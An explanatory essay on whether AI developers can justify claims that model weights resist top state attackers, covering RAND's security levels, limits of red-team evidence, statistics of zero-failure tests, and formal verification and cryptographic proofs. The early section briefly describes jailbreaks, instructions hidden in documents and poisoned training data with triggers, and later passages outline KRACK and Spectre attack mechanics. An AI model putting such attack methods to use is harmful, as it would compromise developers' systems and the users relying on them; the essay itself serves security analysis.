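# Claiming That an AI System Can Withstand State Attackers Without Testing It Against Them

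## The claim, the attackers and the kinds of evidence

Companies that build advanced AI models try to protect them from thieves and saboteurs, the most capable of whom work for the intelligence services of a few states. To support a claim that its model is safe from lesser attackers, a developer can hire a red team, meaning people or programs that attack the system as a real adversary would, and report what they managed to do. It cannot test a claim of safety from a leading state's intelligence service this way, because no developer can engage such a service to spend years on a trial break-in. That claim has to rest on other evidence, and the question is what evidence is available and how well it supports the claim.

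### What there is to protect

A model's abilities lie in its weights, the numbers adjusted during training to improve its performance. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report for the American research organisation RAND, explains why a thief would want them. It cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, but gives an estimate of less than half a cent per thousand tokens for running such a model (a token is a word or a piece of one). To run a stolen copy, a thief needs only computing power and the model's architecture, its basic structure, which the weights themselves may reveal. The developer's safeguards and monitoring no longer apply, and the developer cannot recall the model. The report counts at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently.

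An attacker can also manipulate the model's behaviour without stealing its weights. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model past its safeguards, and a universal jailbreak is a reusable prompt method that defeats them across most harmful requests in a domain. Attackers can also hide instructions in a document the model will read, or add poisoned examples to its training data so that it later misbehaves when triggered. Regan (2026), in *AI could breach government and business defenses in months*, reported for CNN that the US government had ordered the AI company Anthropic to suspend the use of its most advanced models by foreign nationals. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable, its public model. Such a jailbreak works through the interface that ordinary customers use, so even perfect protection of the weights would not stop it.

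Judging whether a system is "safe" requires a threat model, which is a statement of who the attacker is, what it can do and what it wants. When Nevo and colleagues write about states, they mostly assume a foreign intelligence service that wants to copy the weights in secret. They add that a developer will have a much harder time in a country whose own services have a history of using state power at home. Their list of 38 attack methods runs from password guessing and bribery to military takeover, and a defence against one may do nothing against another.

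### Five attackers and five levels

The usual names for the attackers also come from RAND (2024). It divides attacks into five "operational capacity" categories, OC1 to OC5, according to the people, time and money behind a single operation, and defines a matching security level for each, SL1 to SL5.

| Attacker category | An operation comparable to | A system at the matching level |
|---|---|---|
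| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise, several days, up to $1,000, no existing infrastructure or access | SL1 "can likely thwart" them |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000, some personal attack infrastructure | SL2 "can likely thwart" most of them |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million, major attack infrastructure; or an insider with few resources and a lot of access | SL3 "can likely thwart" them |
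| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, a year, up to $10 million, vast infrastructure and state resources such as legal cover | SL4 "can likely thwart" most of them |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, years of work, up to $1 billion, state-level access developed over decades | SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of them |

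The category titles are only illustrations, and the definitions by resources override them. The scale ranks operations, not states, so the same state appears at two levels. The top cyber-capable nations can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers the few operations they care about most. A developer who says it is safe from a certain country therefore hasn't specified how badly that country wants the model.

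An OC5 operation has ten times the people and a hundred times the budget of an OC4 operation. The budget understates the difference because it covers only that operation, and the state also uses tools it has already paid for, including zero-days (software flaws the vendor does not yet know about). RAND therefore warns against judging a system by what it would cost to break into, since a state that already has such tools can carry out another attack for far less than it cost to develop them.

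The headcounts need not be literal either. RAND defines the categories by what an operation is comparable to, so a small team with very capable AI agents could in principle mount an OC4 or OC5 operation. Regan reported that the intelligence agencies of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned in June 2026 that models able to launch cyberattacks that overwhelm government and business defences were months away. If the agencies are right, more actors will reach the upper categories, and claims of resistance will need to be reassessed each year, even if they were sound when made.

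The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort that brings together security engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators, is writing a standard for the top level. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), its preliminary draft of March 2026, assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts who spend years on the operation with budgets up to $1 billion. This description comes almost word for word from RAND's definition of OC5, so the agreement between the two documents is not independent evidence that the figures are right.

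The two documents cover different attacker goals. RAND's levels concern only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights, and RAND expressly excludes tampering with a model and misuse through its legitimate interface. A developer could meet SL5 in RAND's sense and still run a model that a patient customer can jailbreak. Thiergart and colleagues want to protect the secrecy, integrity and availability of a developer's critical assets, including the data that goes into a model. But they also write that the best available defences against adversarial content are insufficient against sophisticated attackers, and they list reliable detection of such content as an open question, so their draft sets an aim for model behaviour with no known way to achieve it.

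*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), another RAND report, adds five levels for a different asset, the research know-how behind a model. It renames the 2024 levels "weight SLs" to distinguish the two scales, and suggests that an organisation might reasonably hold its weights at level 4 and its know-how at level 2. A claim to be at SL5 is therefore incomplete unless it names the asset.

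### The weaker verb at the top

RAND words its definition of SL5, the top level of its scale, differently from the other four. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, which is false if the system would probably fail against them. An SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" its attackers, so the definition requires only that the claim be plausible. Under a strict reading, a system could meet this definition and still lose its weights to the first serious attempt to steal them, provided that the case for its security was credible beforehand.

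So "Securing AI Model Weights" describes the lower levels in terms of what is likely, but accepts a weaker standard for the highest, a defensible argument. This fits the disagreement among the experts consulted. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against everybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. It would be odd to define a level by a probability that informed people put anywhere from near zero to near one.

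The word "most" weakens the SL5 claim a little further. It occurs at SL2 and SL4 too, but at SL5 there are only a handful of operations, and one success is enough to lose the weights. Suppose that a system defeats each top-priority operation with a probability of 0.8, and that the outcomes are independent. The chance that it survives five such operations is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 0.33. The system would be expected to thwart four of the five attacks, which is most of them, but it would more likely than not lose its weights.

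Other descriptions of SL5 omit the original wording's reference to claiming. In introducing the levels, RAND itself uses the shorthand that an SL5 system "is protected from" top-priority operations. Thiergart and colleagues write that SL5 "could plausibly thwart" them, which is a statement about the system rather than about what can be claimed for it. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the SL5 Task Force's web page about the project, uses "capable of withstanding operations", with no hedge. These are different standards, and a developer who meets the original wording does not necessarily meet the web page's, although both are called SL5.

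None of these authors thinks that anyone has met either standard. RAND wrote in 2024 that achieving SL5 was not currently possible. Nevo's later essay, *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, finds no existing facility that can both make full use of a frontier AI system and defend it against such operations. The SL5 Task Force also places current best practice below SL5.

### Three claims that sound alike

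When a developer says that its system "meets SL5", it may be asserting any of the following:

1. The controls claim: the measures on a certain list are in place.
2. The conditional claim: if certain stated assumptions hold, the system resists the attacker.
3. The outright claim: the system resists the attacker.

The controls claim is the easiest to check. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) proposes 262 controls for the middle of the scale, adapted from a catalogue of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They address 31 attack methods and are designed so that a developer could put them in place within six to twelve months. An auditor can go through such a list and confirm that the measures exist, but this does not show that they suffice. In its 2024 report, RAND calls its lists of measures "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime"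 and describes them as an estimated minimum.

The measures listed for a level are a minimum, so a developer that lacks several of them has probably not reached it. Having them all is only weak evidence that a developer has reached the level, because one forgotten copy of the weights on a weaker server can undo an otherwise thorough defence, and because RAND assumes that states have methods which no list yet includes. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues likewise intend their levels to describe what an organisation would probably have to do to protect a particular asset against a particular adversary. A developer that concludes it can resist an adversary because it has done what resistance requires is treating a necessary condition as a sufficient one.

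RAND uses "SL5" to mean both an outcome, resistance to most OC5 operations, and a list of recommended measures. A developer that has adopted the measures can therefore truthfully say "we have implemented SL5" even if its system can't resist most OC5 operations. Readers will usually take the claim to mean that the system can resist them.

A conditional claim is more ambitious, and its value depends on the condition. Thiergart and colleagues give an example from current commercial AI chips, some of which can shield data from the rest of the computer while processing it. The threat models for these chips exclude physical attacks, so the claim is roughly that the data stays private if nobody tampers with the hardware. Against a criminal gang on another continent, that condition takes almost nothing away from the claim. The claim is just as true against an operation that includes people trained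 in physical intrusion and the recruitment of insiders, but it is less useful to the developer because it assumes away much of what is in dispute.

Governments and the public want to know whether the outright claim is true, but it follows from the conditional claim only if every assumption is true. An OC5 attacker can choose which assumption to break. By definition it also has expertise years ahead of anything public, so any assumption about what it cannot do depends on knowledge the developer does not have.

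### Tests, theoretical claims and what supports them

In an empirical test of security, somebody attacks the system, or a faithful copy of it, and observers record what happens. A theoretical claim is a claim of resistance based on proofs, physical limits, design or expert judgement, without a test against the attacker it names. If a developer has paid for a hundred red-team exercises but no OC5 attacker took part, its claim about OC5 is still theoretical, because it uses results against some attackers to infer how the system would fare against another. Nevo argues that commercial testers cannot reproduce the techniques of states, and he wants American military and intelligence agencies to attack strategically important AI systems every quarter with their own tools. Such exercises would leave much less to inference, but they would not remove it, because a quarterly exercise is still much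 smaller than an operation that lasts for years.

Theoretical support comes in several kinds, not all of which support the same claim. Formal verification is a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program or circuit meets its written specification. The resulting security claim is conditional almost by definition. One condition is that the proof's omissions from the trusted computing base, the parts of a system that must work correctly for it to be secure, are sound. Physical arguments are based on how much data a connection can carry or whether a connection exists at all. An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a system and the outside world. The main concern with an air gap is the assumption that no side channel exists. A side channel is an unintended path, such as timing, power use or radio emissions, through which information leaks.

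Expert judgement is often confidence that several layers of defence will not all fail together. That confidence can be undermined by common-cause failure, in which one event or flaw defeats several supposedly independent defences at once. Bribing a single administrator may be enough to cause this. Certification by an outside body mostly supports the controls claim. Some engineers set out the whole argument as an assurance case, which links a top claim to sub-claims, evidence and stated assumptions so that a critic can find the assumption on which the rest depends.

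A developer might also offer as evidence that nobody has ever broken in. This is some evidence of security against amateurs, since amateurs tend to be noticed. But RAND reports that most intrusions by advanced groups last for years before anyone discovers them, and many of the national security experts it consulted said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. So if a state had already copied the weights, the developer might well still have no break-in on record.

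## What testing can establish about security

A developer that has no break-in on record can pay people to attempt one. This removes part of the uncertainty, because hired attackers, unlike spies, report their successes. If the testers copy the weights, the system does not resist attackers of their kind, but it may still be vulnerable to them if they fail, because they might have succeeded with a method they did not try.

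### Why one success outweighs many failures

*Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) turns this asymmetry into a general argument. A secure system is one that will avoid bad outcomes in the future. Observing a bad outcome shows that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that a system is secure, because none can rule out a bad outcome later. *Guarantees in Security* (Böhme, 2024) gives an example from a 2024 hacking contest, where one man broke into Chrome, Firefox, Safari and Edge, all of which professionals had spent years trying to harden.

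Herley takes his standard from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a theory is unscientific if it is unfalsifiable, meaning that no conceivable event could refute it. The claim that certain measures are sufficient for security meets this standard, because one successful attack on a system that has them would refute it. Nothing could refute the claim that a measure is necessary, because that would require finding a secure system without the measure, and no observation can show that a system is secure. Herley has used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but this doesn't refute the rule that passwords must be longer, because an attacker may not have tried his account yet.

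Both kinds of claim occur in the debate about AI security. "This system resists most top-priority state operations" is a claim of sufficiency, and a theft could count against it. RAND describes its lists of measures as an estimated minimum, which is a claim of necessity, so no developer's experience could show that one of the measures was unnecessary. Herley worries that such lists only grow, because a new attack is a reason to add a measure but nothing is a reason to remove one. This matters for a developer with a limited budget, since useless measures take money from useful ones.

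He assumes that people recognise a bad outcome when it happens. That is reasonable for an emptied bank account, but a theft of model weights can go unnoticed for years. Tests cannot confirm security, but one reason to commission them is that they are among the few situations in which a successful attack is sure to be noticed.

### What 300 failed attempts show

Failed attempts still provide some evidence of security, and the rule of three is a standard way to calculate how much. If an event has not occurred in *n* cases, and *n* is above 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) explained the rule to surgeons who were reporting operations without complications.

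Suppose that every attempt to break into a system has the same probability *p* of success, and that the attempts are independent. The probability that 300 attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^300. The upper limit is the value of *p* at which this falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

If *p* were higher than about 1%, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be less than 5%, consistent with the rule.

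Even at a success rate of 1%, an attacker who keeps trying is likely to succeed. The probability that at least one of 300 further attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. It is 95% because the upper limit is defined as the success rate at which 300 attempts would all fail only 5% of the time. The test therefore has not ruled out a 95% chance that a second series of 300 attempts would breach the system. To lower the upper limit on that chance to 5%, the testers would need about 17,500 failures in a row.

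The upper limit does not imply that the second series has a 95% chance of success. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns against using upper limits to make further predictions, and recommends weighting all the possible rates by prior knowledge. An analyst who starts by treating every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely will conclude, after 300 failures, that the next 300 attempts have about a 50% chance of at least one success. Another common starting point gives more weight to rates near 0 and near 1, and yields about 29%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that the rule overstates risk even more when someone combines several such limits, as a developer might for the separate defences of one system.

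So the same 300 failures are compatible with answers from 29% to 95%. To choose among them, the analyst needs information about the attacker that the test does not provide.

### Why a state's attempts are not a random sample

Even the most pessimistic of these figures holds only if future attempts come from the same population as the test attempts. A surgeon's next 300 patients may resemble the last 300, but attackers choose what to try. If all 300 test attempts came over the network, the 1% limit applies only to network attacks and doesn't cover a state that bribes an engineer.

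The coverage of a test is also unknown. *Missing data as data* compares a city where 99% of the population report no burglaries with one where only 10% have reported none. We can conclude that burglary is at least rare in the first city, but we can say much less about the second. This comparison relies on being able to count a city's residents. Nobody has a list of all the ways into a data centre, so nobody can say whether 300 attempts cover most of them or hardly any.

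Attackers can also learn about the defences from each failed attempt, so their success rate may rise from one attempt to the next, but the calculation is valid only if that rate stays constant. They share methods, so once one group has found a technique that works, every group that receives it may go from almost no chance of success to near certainty.

Shared methods weaken the test as well as the forecast. If the 300 attempts came from ten teams, and each team tried thirty small variations on one idea that would all succeed or fail together, the test contains only ten independent results. The upper limit on the chance that a new idea succeeds is then 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or 26%, and an attacker with a thousand experts will have more than ten ideas.

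An early experiment shows how closely such results depend on who makes the attempts. A *Conference Report* from a 1996 meeting on computer assurance describes how researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden had students try to breach a system, in order to measure security by the effort a break-in takes. The times between breaches appeared to follow an exponential distribution with an expected value of four hours. This is a real measurement of those students' effort, but it gives no basis for estimating the effort professionals would need, let alone an operation with secret tools and years to use them.

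Medical reviewers face a milder form of the problem. When a study reports zero harmful events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, and how many patients they followed and for how long. Red teams do well on thoroughness because they know whether they got in, but a test that ends after a few weeks is too short, since a state can place an insider and wait for years.

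A red-team test can also make a system look less secure than it is. Testers may receive source code and passwords that a real attacker would have to steal, and the developer can repair whatever they find. A good red team therefore probably overstates the danger from amateurs. An OC5 operation, however, has more money, time and secret knowledge than the testers, and each of these differences makes the test more likely to understate the danger.

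In *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit* (2017), Herley and van Oorschot reject the view of some security researchers that their field cannot be scientific because its opponents adapt. They point out that pathogens also evolve, and biologists still study them. But they also insist that measuring one botnet, a network of hijacked computers, supports no conclusion about other botnets unless one knows how representative it is. By the same reasoning, a red team's failure is good evidence about that team and others like it, but not about a state.

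### Claims that a test can refute

Testing can still refute a security claim if the claim states the conditions under which it should hold, as Herley proposes. In their joint paper, he and van Oorschot write that a theory on which X should never happen under assumptions A, B and C is refuted as soon as somebody shows X happening under them. A developer could claim, for example, that ten professionals with the source code and one employee's password cannot copy the weights within six months, and ten professionals could then try under those conditions. If they fail, the claim has at least been exposed to refutation, and Herley and van Oorschot place the most trust in claims that have survived determined attempts to refute them.

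A security claim that doesn't specify an attacker can't be refuted. *Biological Complexity and Cryptographic Secrecy* audited 24 security claims for schemes that derive encryption keys from biological material or data, and found none fully supported. A recurring reason was that the claims didn't specify an attacker. Several designers offered statistical tests of randomness as evidence of strength, but an attacker may still be able to reproduce a key that looks random.

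Naming an attacker helps only if the description is precise. Herley's example of a bad condition is "given a sufficiently motivated attacker", which is so vague that nobody could show that a test had met it. The definition of OC5 is better because it gives numbers for staff and budget, but its reference to expertise years ahead of the public state of the art is also vague. A developer could therefore respond to a theft by saying that the thief must have exceeded OC5, and a critic could dismiss a failed attack by saying that the attackers fell short of it. Since RAND's wording for SL5 also requires only a plausible claim, the SL5 claim is very hard to refute by Herley's standard. To make it testable, a developer has to break it into narrower claims, each with its own attacker and assumptions.

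Tests are especially useful for checking assumptions, including those behind mathematical proofs. A proof applies to a model of a system and cannot show that the real system matches the model. Herley and van Oorschot value a proof because it "concentrates doubt on the assumptions". Testers can then focus on those assumptions. Böhme describes a study of two processor designs that isolate sensitive programs from the rest of a computer. Both designs had proofs of security, but the researchers identified nine assumptions the proofs relied on and showed how an attacker could exploit each one.

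Testing can also support a proof. *The HACMS program* describes how the computer scientist John Regehr ran randomly generated tests on compilers, the programs that turn source code into machine instructions. He reported 325 bugs. The ones in CompCert, a compiler with a proof of correctness, were only in a part that the proof did not cover and in its model of the hardware. In about six years of processor time, the tests found no case in which CompCert produced wrong code. That result is more persuasive than a clean test alone because the proof gives a separate reason to expect it.

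Some assumptions cannot be tested. Herley observes that a successful attack will expose a defender's mistake about what an attacker cannot do, but nothing will expose a mistake about what an attacker can do. OC5 is mostly a list of things that attackers can do, so if RAND has overrated the leading states, developers will never learn it from experience.

Böhme wants to routinely attack the system, find the assumption that failed, correct both the system and the proof, and attack again. He believes that this gradually closes the gap between proofs and real systems, which, on his reading, Herley and van Oorschot treat as insurmountable. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because his procedure stops when nobody can find another attack, and that is again an absence of evidence. He accepts this when he writes that no technique is effective in absolute terms.

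The routine also depends on people reporting what they find. Böhme suggests paying them through bug bounties, and regards a bounty as an economic guarantee that breaking the system costs at least the sum on offer. He cites prices of $2.5 million to $3 million for a complete set of flaws that gives lasting control of a phone, and one broker's offer of $20 million. An OC5 budget of $1 billion would cover fifty purchases at $20 million each. An unclaimed $20 million bounty is therefore fairly good evidence that a system can withstand criminals, but weak evidence that it can withstand a state, which would prefer to keep a flaw secret anyway.

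### If a state did take the test

Suppose a leading state agreed to mount a full top-priority operation against a developer's system, and failed. If the whole operation counts as one trial, the earlier formula becomes 1 − *p* = 0.05, and the upper limit on the success rate is 95%, so a single failure rules out very little. To show with the same confidence that the system thwarts more than half of such operations, the developer would need five consecutive failures. To show that each operation has at most a 5% chance of success, it would need 59 consecutive failures, at up to $1 billion each. By the end of those operations, both the system and the attackers' tools would have changed.

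A developer that cannot arrange such a test loses strong evidence, but even that test could not have proved its system secure. The strength of the evidence depends on how likely the test was to expose a weak system. Suppose, using invented figures, that an informed observer thinks it 50% likely that a system can resist a state. If an ordinary red team would break into a system without that resistance only 10% of the time, the team's failure to break in should raise the observer's estimate to about 53%. If a state's own team would break in 80% of the time, its failure should raise the estimate to about 83%. A favourable result adds little if a weak system would probably have produced it too, whether it comes from a test, a proof, a physical measurement or an expert's opinion.

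## Mathematical proof of software, hardware and cryptography

A red team can report only on the attacks it tried, and no team can try every possible attack. A program that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible inputs, about 3.4 × 10^38. A tester who tried a billion billion of them every second would need about eleven trillion years. A proof can cover them all in a few lines. For example, the proof that *x* + *y* = *y* + *x* covers every pair of numbers because it uses only properties that all numbers share.

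Formal verification applies this kind of argument to programs and circuits. It is appealing at SL5 because a theorem such as "no input makes this program write outside its own memory" covers every input, whoever chooses it. If the theorem is true of the real machine, it holds against a thousand experts with secret tools as well as against a student, and nobody has to imitate those experts to confirm it. The attacker's skill still matters wherever the machine differs from the theorem's mathematical model of it.

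### The seL4 kernel, from specification to machine code

The best-known verified system is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that needs full control of the processor. Everything else runs on top of it in separate components. According to *The HACMS program*, seL4 has about 10,000 lines of C code, and its proof has about 480,000 lines. The seL4 team estimated that it spent two person-years designing and writing the kernel, 11 proving it correct, and nine improving the proof tools.

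The proof starts from a specification, which describes in formal logic what the kernel should do with every request. As *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) explains, seL4 has an abstract specification and a more detailed, executable one, with the C code below them. The proof shows that every behaviour of a lower layer is also a possible behaviour of the layer above:

behaviours of the C code ⊆ behaviours of the executable specification ⊆ behaviours of the abstract specification

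The C code has no behaviours beyond those in the abstract specification, so if the specification never lets one program overwrite another's memory, the code doesn't either. The team can therefore prove such a property for the specification, which is simpler, and it will also hold for the code.

On some processors, automated tools extend the chain of proof from the C code to the machine code that the processor runs. This helps against a state, which might sabotage the compiler that translates the C code. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* explains that users of these versions do not have to trust the compiler, because the tools check its output. The program Isabelle/HOL checks every step of the main proof, and by design, only a small part of that program has to work correctly for the check to be reliable.

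*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes the security properties that the team then proved. Suppose that component A holds a model's weights, component B runs a public web server, and the access policy gives B no rights over A. One theorem shows that B will never gain more authority than the policy predicts. The integrity theorem shows that B can't change A's data, even if an attacker controls everything B does. The confidentiality theorem shows that if two runs of the system differ only in what A contains, B observes the same thing in both, since any difference would reveal something about the weights.

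Each of these strong statements has conditions. The team assumes that about 340 lines of low-level assembly code and 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct. It also assumes that the hardware works as the model predicts and that nobody has tampered with it. Devices that read and write memory without going through the processor must be absent or well behaved. The confidentiality theorem covers only the information channels in the hardware model, and the project states that the model omits some real ones, including timing.

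The kernel's history suggests that problems tend to arise from these conditions. The seL4 project reports no functional defect in the verified code since the team completed the correctness proof in 2009. Over the same period, it found small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel, including the start-up code and the assumptions about hardware and compilers. These figures come from the developers, but one would expect this contrast if the proof is sound. An attacker can also read the published list of assumptions and look for weaknesses there first.

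### A red team against verified vehicles

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) tested this kind of software in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. Researchers rebuilt the software of several vehicles, including a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can also carry a crew. A red team led by Draper Laboratory, an American non-profit engineering company, attacked the vehicles before the changes and again at the end of each phase of the programme.

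In the first round, the team had six weeks with the documentation and source code, and found serious vulnerabilities in every unimproved vehicle. It could take over the quadcopter in flight and crash the legitimate operator's computer. This round served as a control. If the same team later failed against the improved vehicles in the same amount of time, the failure would be hard to blame on incompetence.

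The researchers then replaced most of the quadcopter's software, about 80,000 of 100,000 lines according to DARPA's account of the programme, *HACMS*. They proved, among other things, that the quadcopter would discard any message without valid credentials. The red team again had six weeks and the full source code, but could not break in.

In the second phase, the quadcopter's mission computer now ran seL4 with two partitions, one for security-critical code and the other for Linux and an unverified camera application. The researchers gave the red team administrator rights inside the Linux partition from the start. The red team destroyed the camera application, but after six weeks it had neither escaped from the partition nor disturbed the flight. Boeing's engineers arranged the software of the Little Bird helicopter in a similar way. In February 2017, the helicopter flew with a safety pilot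 aboard while rogue camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked its mission computer. The attack compromised some subsystems without affecting safe flight.

DARPA writes that the system "has yet to be successfully hacked". The red team's final report, Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), is more reserved. It says the researchers achieved an unprecedented level of security against many important classes of attack, but that vulnerabilities remained at the end. The team got one aircraft to leave the area its software was supposed to keep it in, and found a way to make a ground vehicle crash into obstacles because its braking was poorly modelled. In both cases the specification did not match what people wanted from the vehicle. Radio communications also had weaknesses, because the programme had excluded many aspects of them from its scope. Some engineers without expertise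 in verification used the tools wrongly and could believe they had guarantees they lacked.

The two accounts are compatible if DARPA means that nobody broke through the verified partitions, as the theorem predicts. The result is better evidence than an ordinary clean test. If the isolation had a flaw that an attacker with administrator rights could reach, a competent team would have had a fair chance of finding it in six weeks.

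Attackers at OC5 would not follow the programme's rules, however. The researchers assumed correct hardware and an attacker without physical access to the vehicles. The trials also mostly tested integrity, meaning whether attackers could seize or disrupt the controls, so they are more relevant to sabotage of an AI system than to theft of its weights. Theft breaches confidentiality, and seL4's confidentiality theorem does not cover timing channels.

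### What a cryptographic proof shows

The seL4 theorem establishes that the code matches its specification. Security proofs for practical encryption schemes are usually conditional, because nobody has proved that the underlying mathematical problems are hard. They show that breaking a scheme is about as hard as solving a stated problem, such as finding the prime factors of a very large number.

The proof is a recipe called a reduction. Assume that somebody has a program that breaks the scheme in *T* steps. The recipe uses this program to solve the hard problem in *L* × *T* steps, where *L* measures how wasteful the recipe is. If every method of solving the problem needs at least *H* steps, then

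*L* × *T* ≥ *H*, so *T* ≥ *H* / *L*

A cipher's key length can provide a larger margin against money alone than any other part of a security claim. The simplest attack on a cipher with a 128-bit key is to try the 2^128 possible keys one after another. An attacker who tries a billion billion keys per second will need about 5 trillion years on average to find the right one, which is half the time a full search would take. A hundredfold increase in budget, the step from OC4 to OC5, would shorten the average to about 54 billion years if all the money went into guessing. Adding seven bits to the key would more than cancel that advantage.

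The margin exists only if no attack is much faster than trying every key. No proof reduces the security of AES, the standard cipher for stored data, to a simpler problem. The best published attack on its 128-bit version needs about 2^126 steps, a quarter of the number needed to try every key. Cryptographers are confident that no much better attack exists because they have looked for one since the 1990s without success. So the 2^128 figure depends on the same kind of evidence as a red-team report that found no weaknesses, although the testers here include most of the world's academic cryptographers.

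States have been ahead of those academics before. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, who had helped design the older cipher DES at IBM, disclosed that his team had known about differential cryptanalysis, a powerful method of attack, by 1974. The US National Security Agency also knew about it and asked IBM to keep it secret. Academic researchers did not publish the method until around 1990. RAND ascribes this kind of secret lead to OC5 attackers, and in this case it lasted about 15 years.

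A proof can also lose its value while remaining correct. A large enough quantum computer would factor big numbers quickly, which would break any scheme whose security proof assumes that factoring is hard. A thief who copies weights encrypted with such a scheme can keep them until that computer exists and then decrypt them, if they are still worth having.

### Koblitz and Menezes against "provable security"

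In *Another Look at "Provable Security"* (2007), Neal Koblitz, who co-invented elliptic-curve cryptography, and Alfred Menezes criticized how their colleagues used these theorems. They argued that the theorem-and-proof approach is often of limited relevance to cryptography and can mislead the people who rely on it.

One of their complaints concerns the factor *L*. If a problem needs 2^128 steps and the reduction has *L* = 2^60, the theorem guarantees only that an attack needs at least 2^68 steps, which the attacker with a billion billion steps per second would finish in about five minutes. Such an attack may well not exist, but the theorem doesn't rule it out. Designers who cite the proof but choose key sizes as if *L* were 1 are claiming more security than anyone has proved.

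Published proofs can also be wrong. In 1994 Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway proposed OAEP, a method of preparing messages for encryption, which became part of widely used standards. In 2001 Victor Shoup found a gap in the security proof itself. Other cryptographers soon proved that OAEP is secure when combined with RSA, the encryption method used with it in practice, although their proof gave a weaker guarantee for a given key size. OAEP stayed in use, but for seven years its users had trusted it partly because of a flawed proof.

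A proof can make a design worse by leading the designer to remove a safeguard. The designer of a protocol called HMQV dropped a check on incoming public keys because the proof seemed to make it unnecessary. Menezes found that dropping the check made attacks possible in some settings.

Oded Goldreich replied in *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (2006), after an early version of the critique had circulated. He wrote that it felt ridiculous to have to answer such a claim, and accused the critics of misunderstanding decades of theoretical research. Jonathan Katz and Yehuda Lindell argue more calmly in their textbook *Introduction to Modern Cryptography*. They accept that a proof is only as relevant as its definition of security and its assumptions, but, like Herley and van Oorschot, they value it for narrowing the search for faults to that definition and those assumptions. Mistaken proofs may be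 remedied by better-checked ones, such as the machine-checked proof for OAEP that Gilles Barthe and colleagues produced in 2011.

Both sides agree that the theorems are conditional, but they disagree about how much such theorems should influence a design. A developer who wants to encrypt a file of weights can mostly ignore this dispute, because a standard cipher with a 128-bit key is likely to be the strongest part of its defence. A state would try to steal the key, or wait until the weights are in use, when encryption no longer protects them because ordinary AI chips calculate with decrypted weights.

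### Where proved systems have failed

Vulnerabilities found in proved systems help show what a proof doesn't cover. Pedro Fonseca and colleagues, in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), examined three verified programs that keep data consistent across several computers. They found 16 bugs, some of which could crash servers or return wrong results to users. Eleven were in unverified code that connected the verified part to the network and the disk, about which the proofs relied on wrong assumptions. Three were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools. They found no errors in the protocols that the proofs covered.

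KRACK, an attack that Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published in 2017, affected nearly every device with Wi-Fi. When a phone joins a protected network, it exchanges four messages with the access point. After the third, the phone installs an encryption key and starts a counter that must never repeat a value under the same key. If the fourth message doesn't arrive, the access point sends the third again, so an attacker can cause a resend by blocking the fourth. The phone then installs the same key again and resets the counter. Counter values repeat under that key, which lets the attacker decrypt some of the traffic.

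Researchers had published a proof of this exchange in 2005, and KRACK did not contradict it. They had proved that the key stays secret and that outsiders cannot forge the messages, and both remained true. The fault lay in the specification, where nobody had thought to require that a phone install a key only once.

Spectre, an attack that Paul Kocher and colleagues disclosed in 2018, exploits the false assumption that a processor's documented behaviour includes everything an attacker can observe. To save time, a processor guesses which instructions it will need next and starts on them early. If the guess is wrong, it discards the results, but the data it fetched stays in the cache, a small and fast memory. An attacker's program can measure which memory locations have become fast to read and work out a secret from them. A theorem that a program never reads past the end of a list still holds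 for the program's official results, but the processor may read past the end while it is guessing, and the model behind the theorem does not include this guessing. The program can therefore leak a secret even when both it and its specification are correct.

The seL4 team had excluded timing from its theorem, so Spectre didn't refute that either. Sison (2026), in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, describes a method meant to close this gap, called time protection. The kernel divides some caches between programs, clears others whenever it switches programs, and makes every switch take a fixed time. Sison also shows how easily a leak can remain. If one program may only write to a shared page of memory and another may only read it, information can still flow from the reader to the writer, because reading disturbs the cache and the writer can detect this from its own timing.

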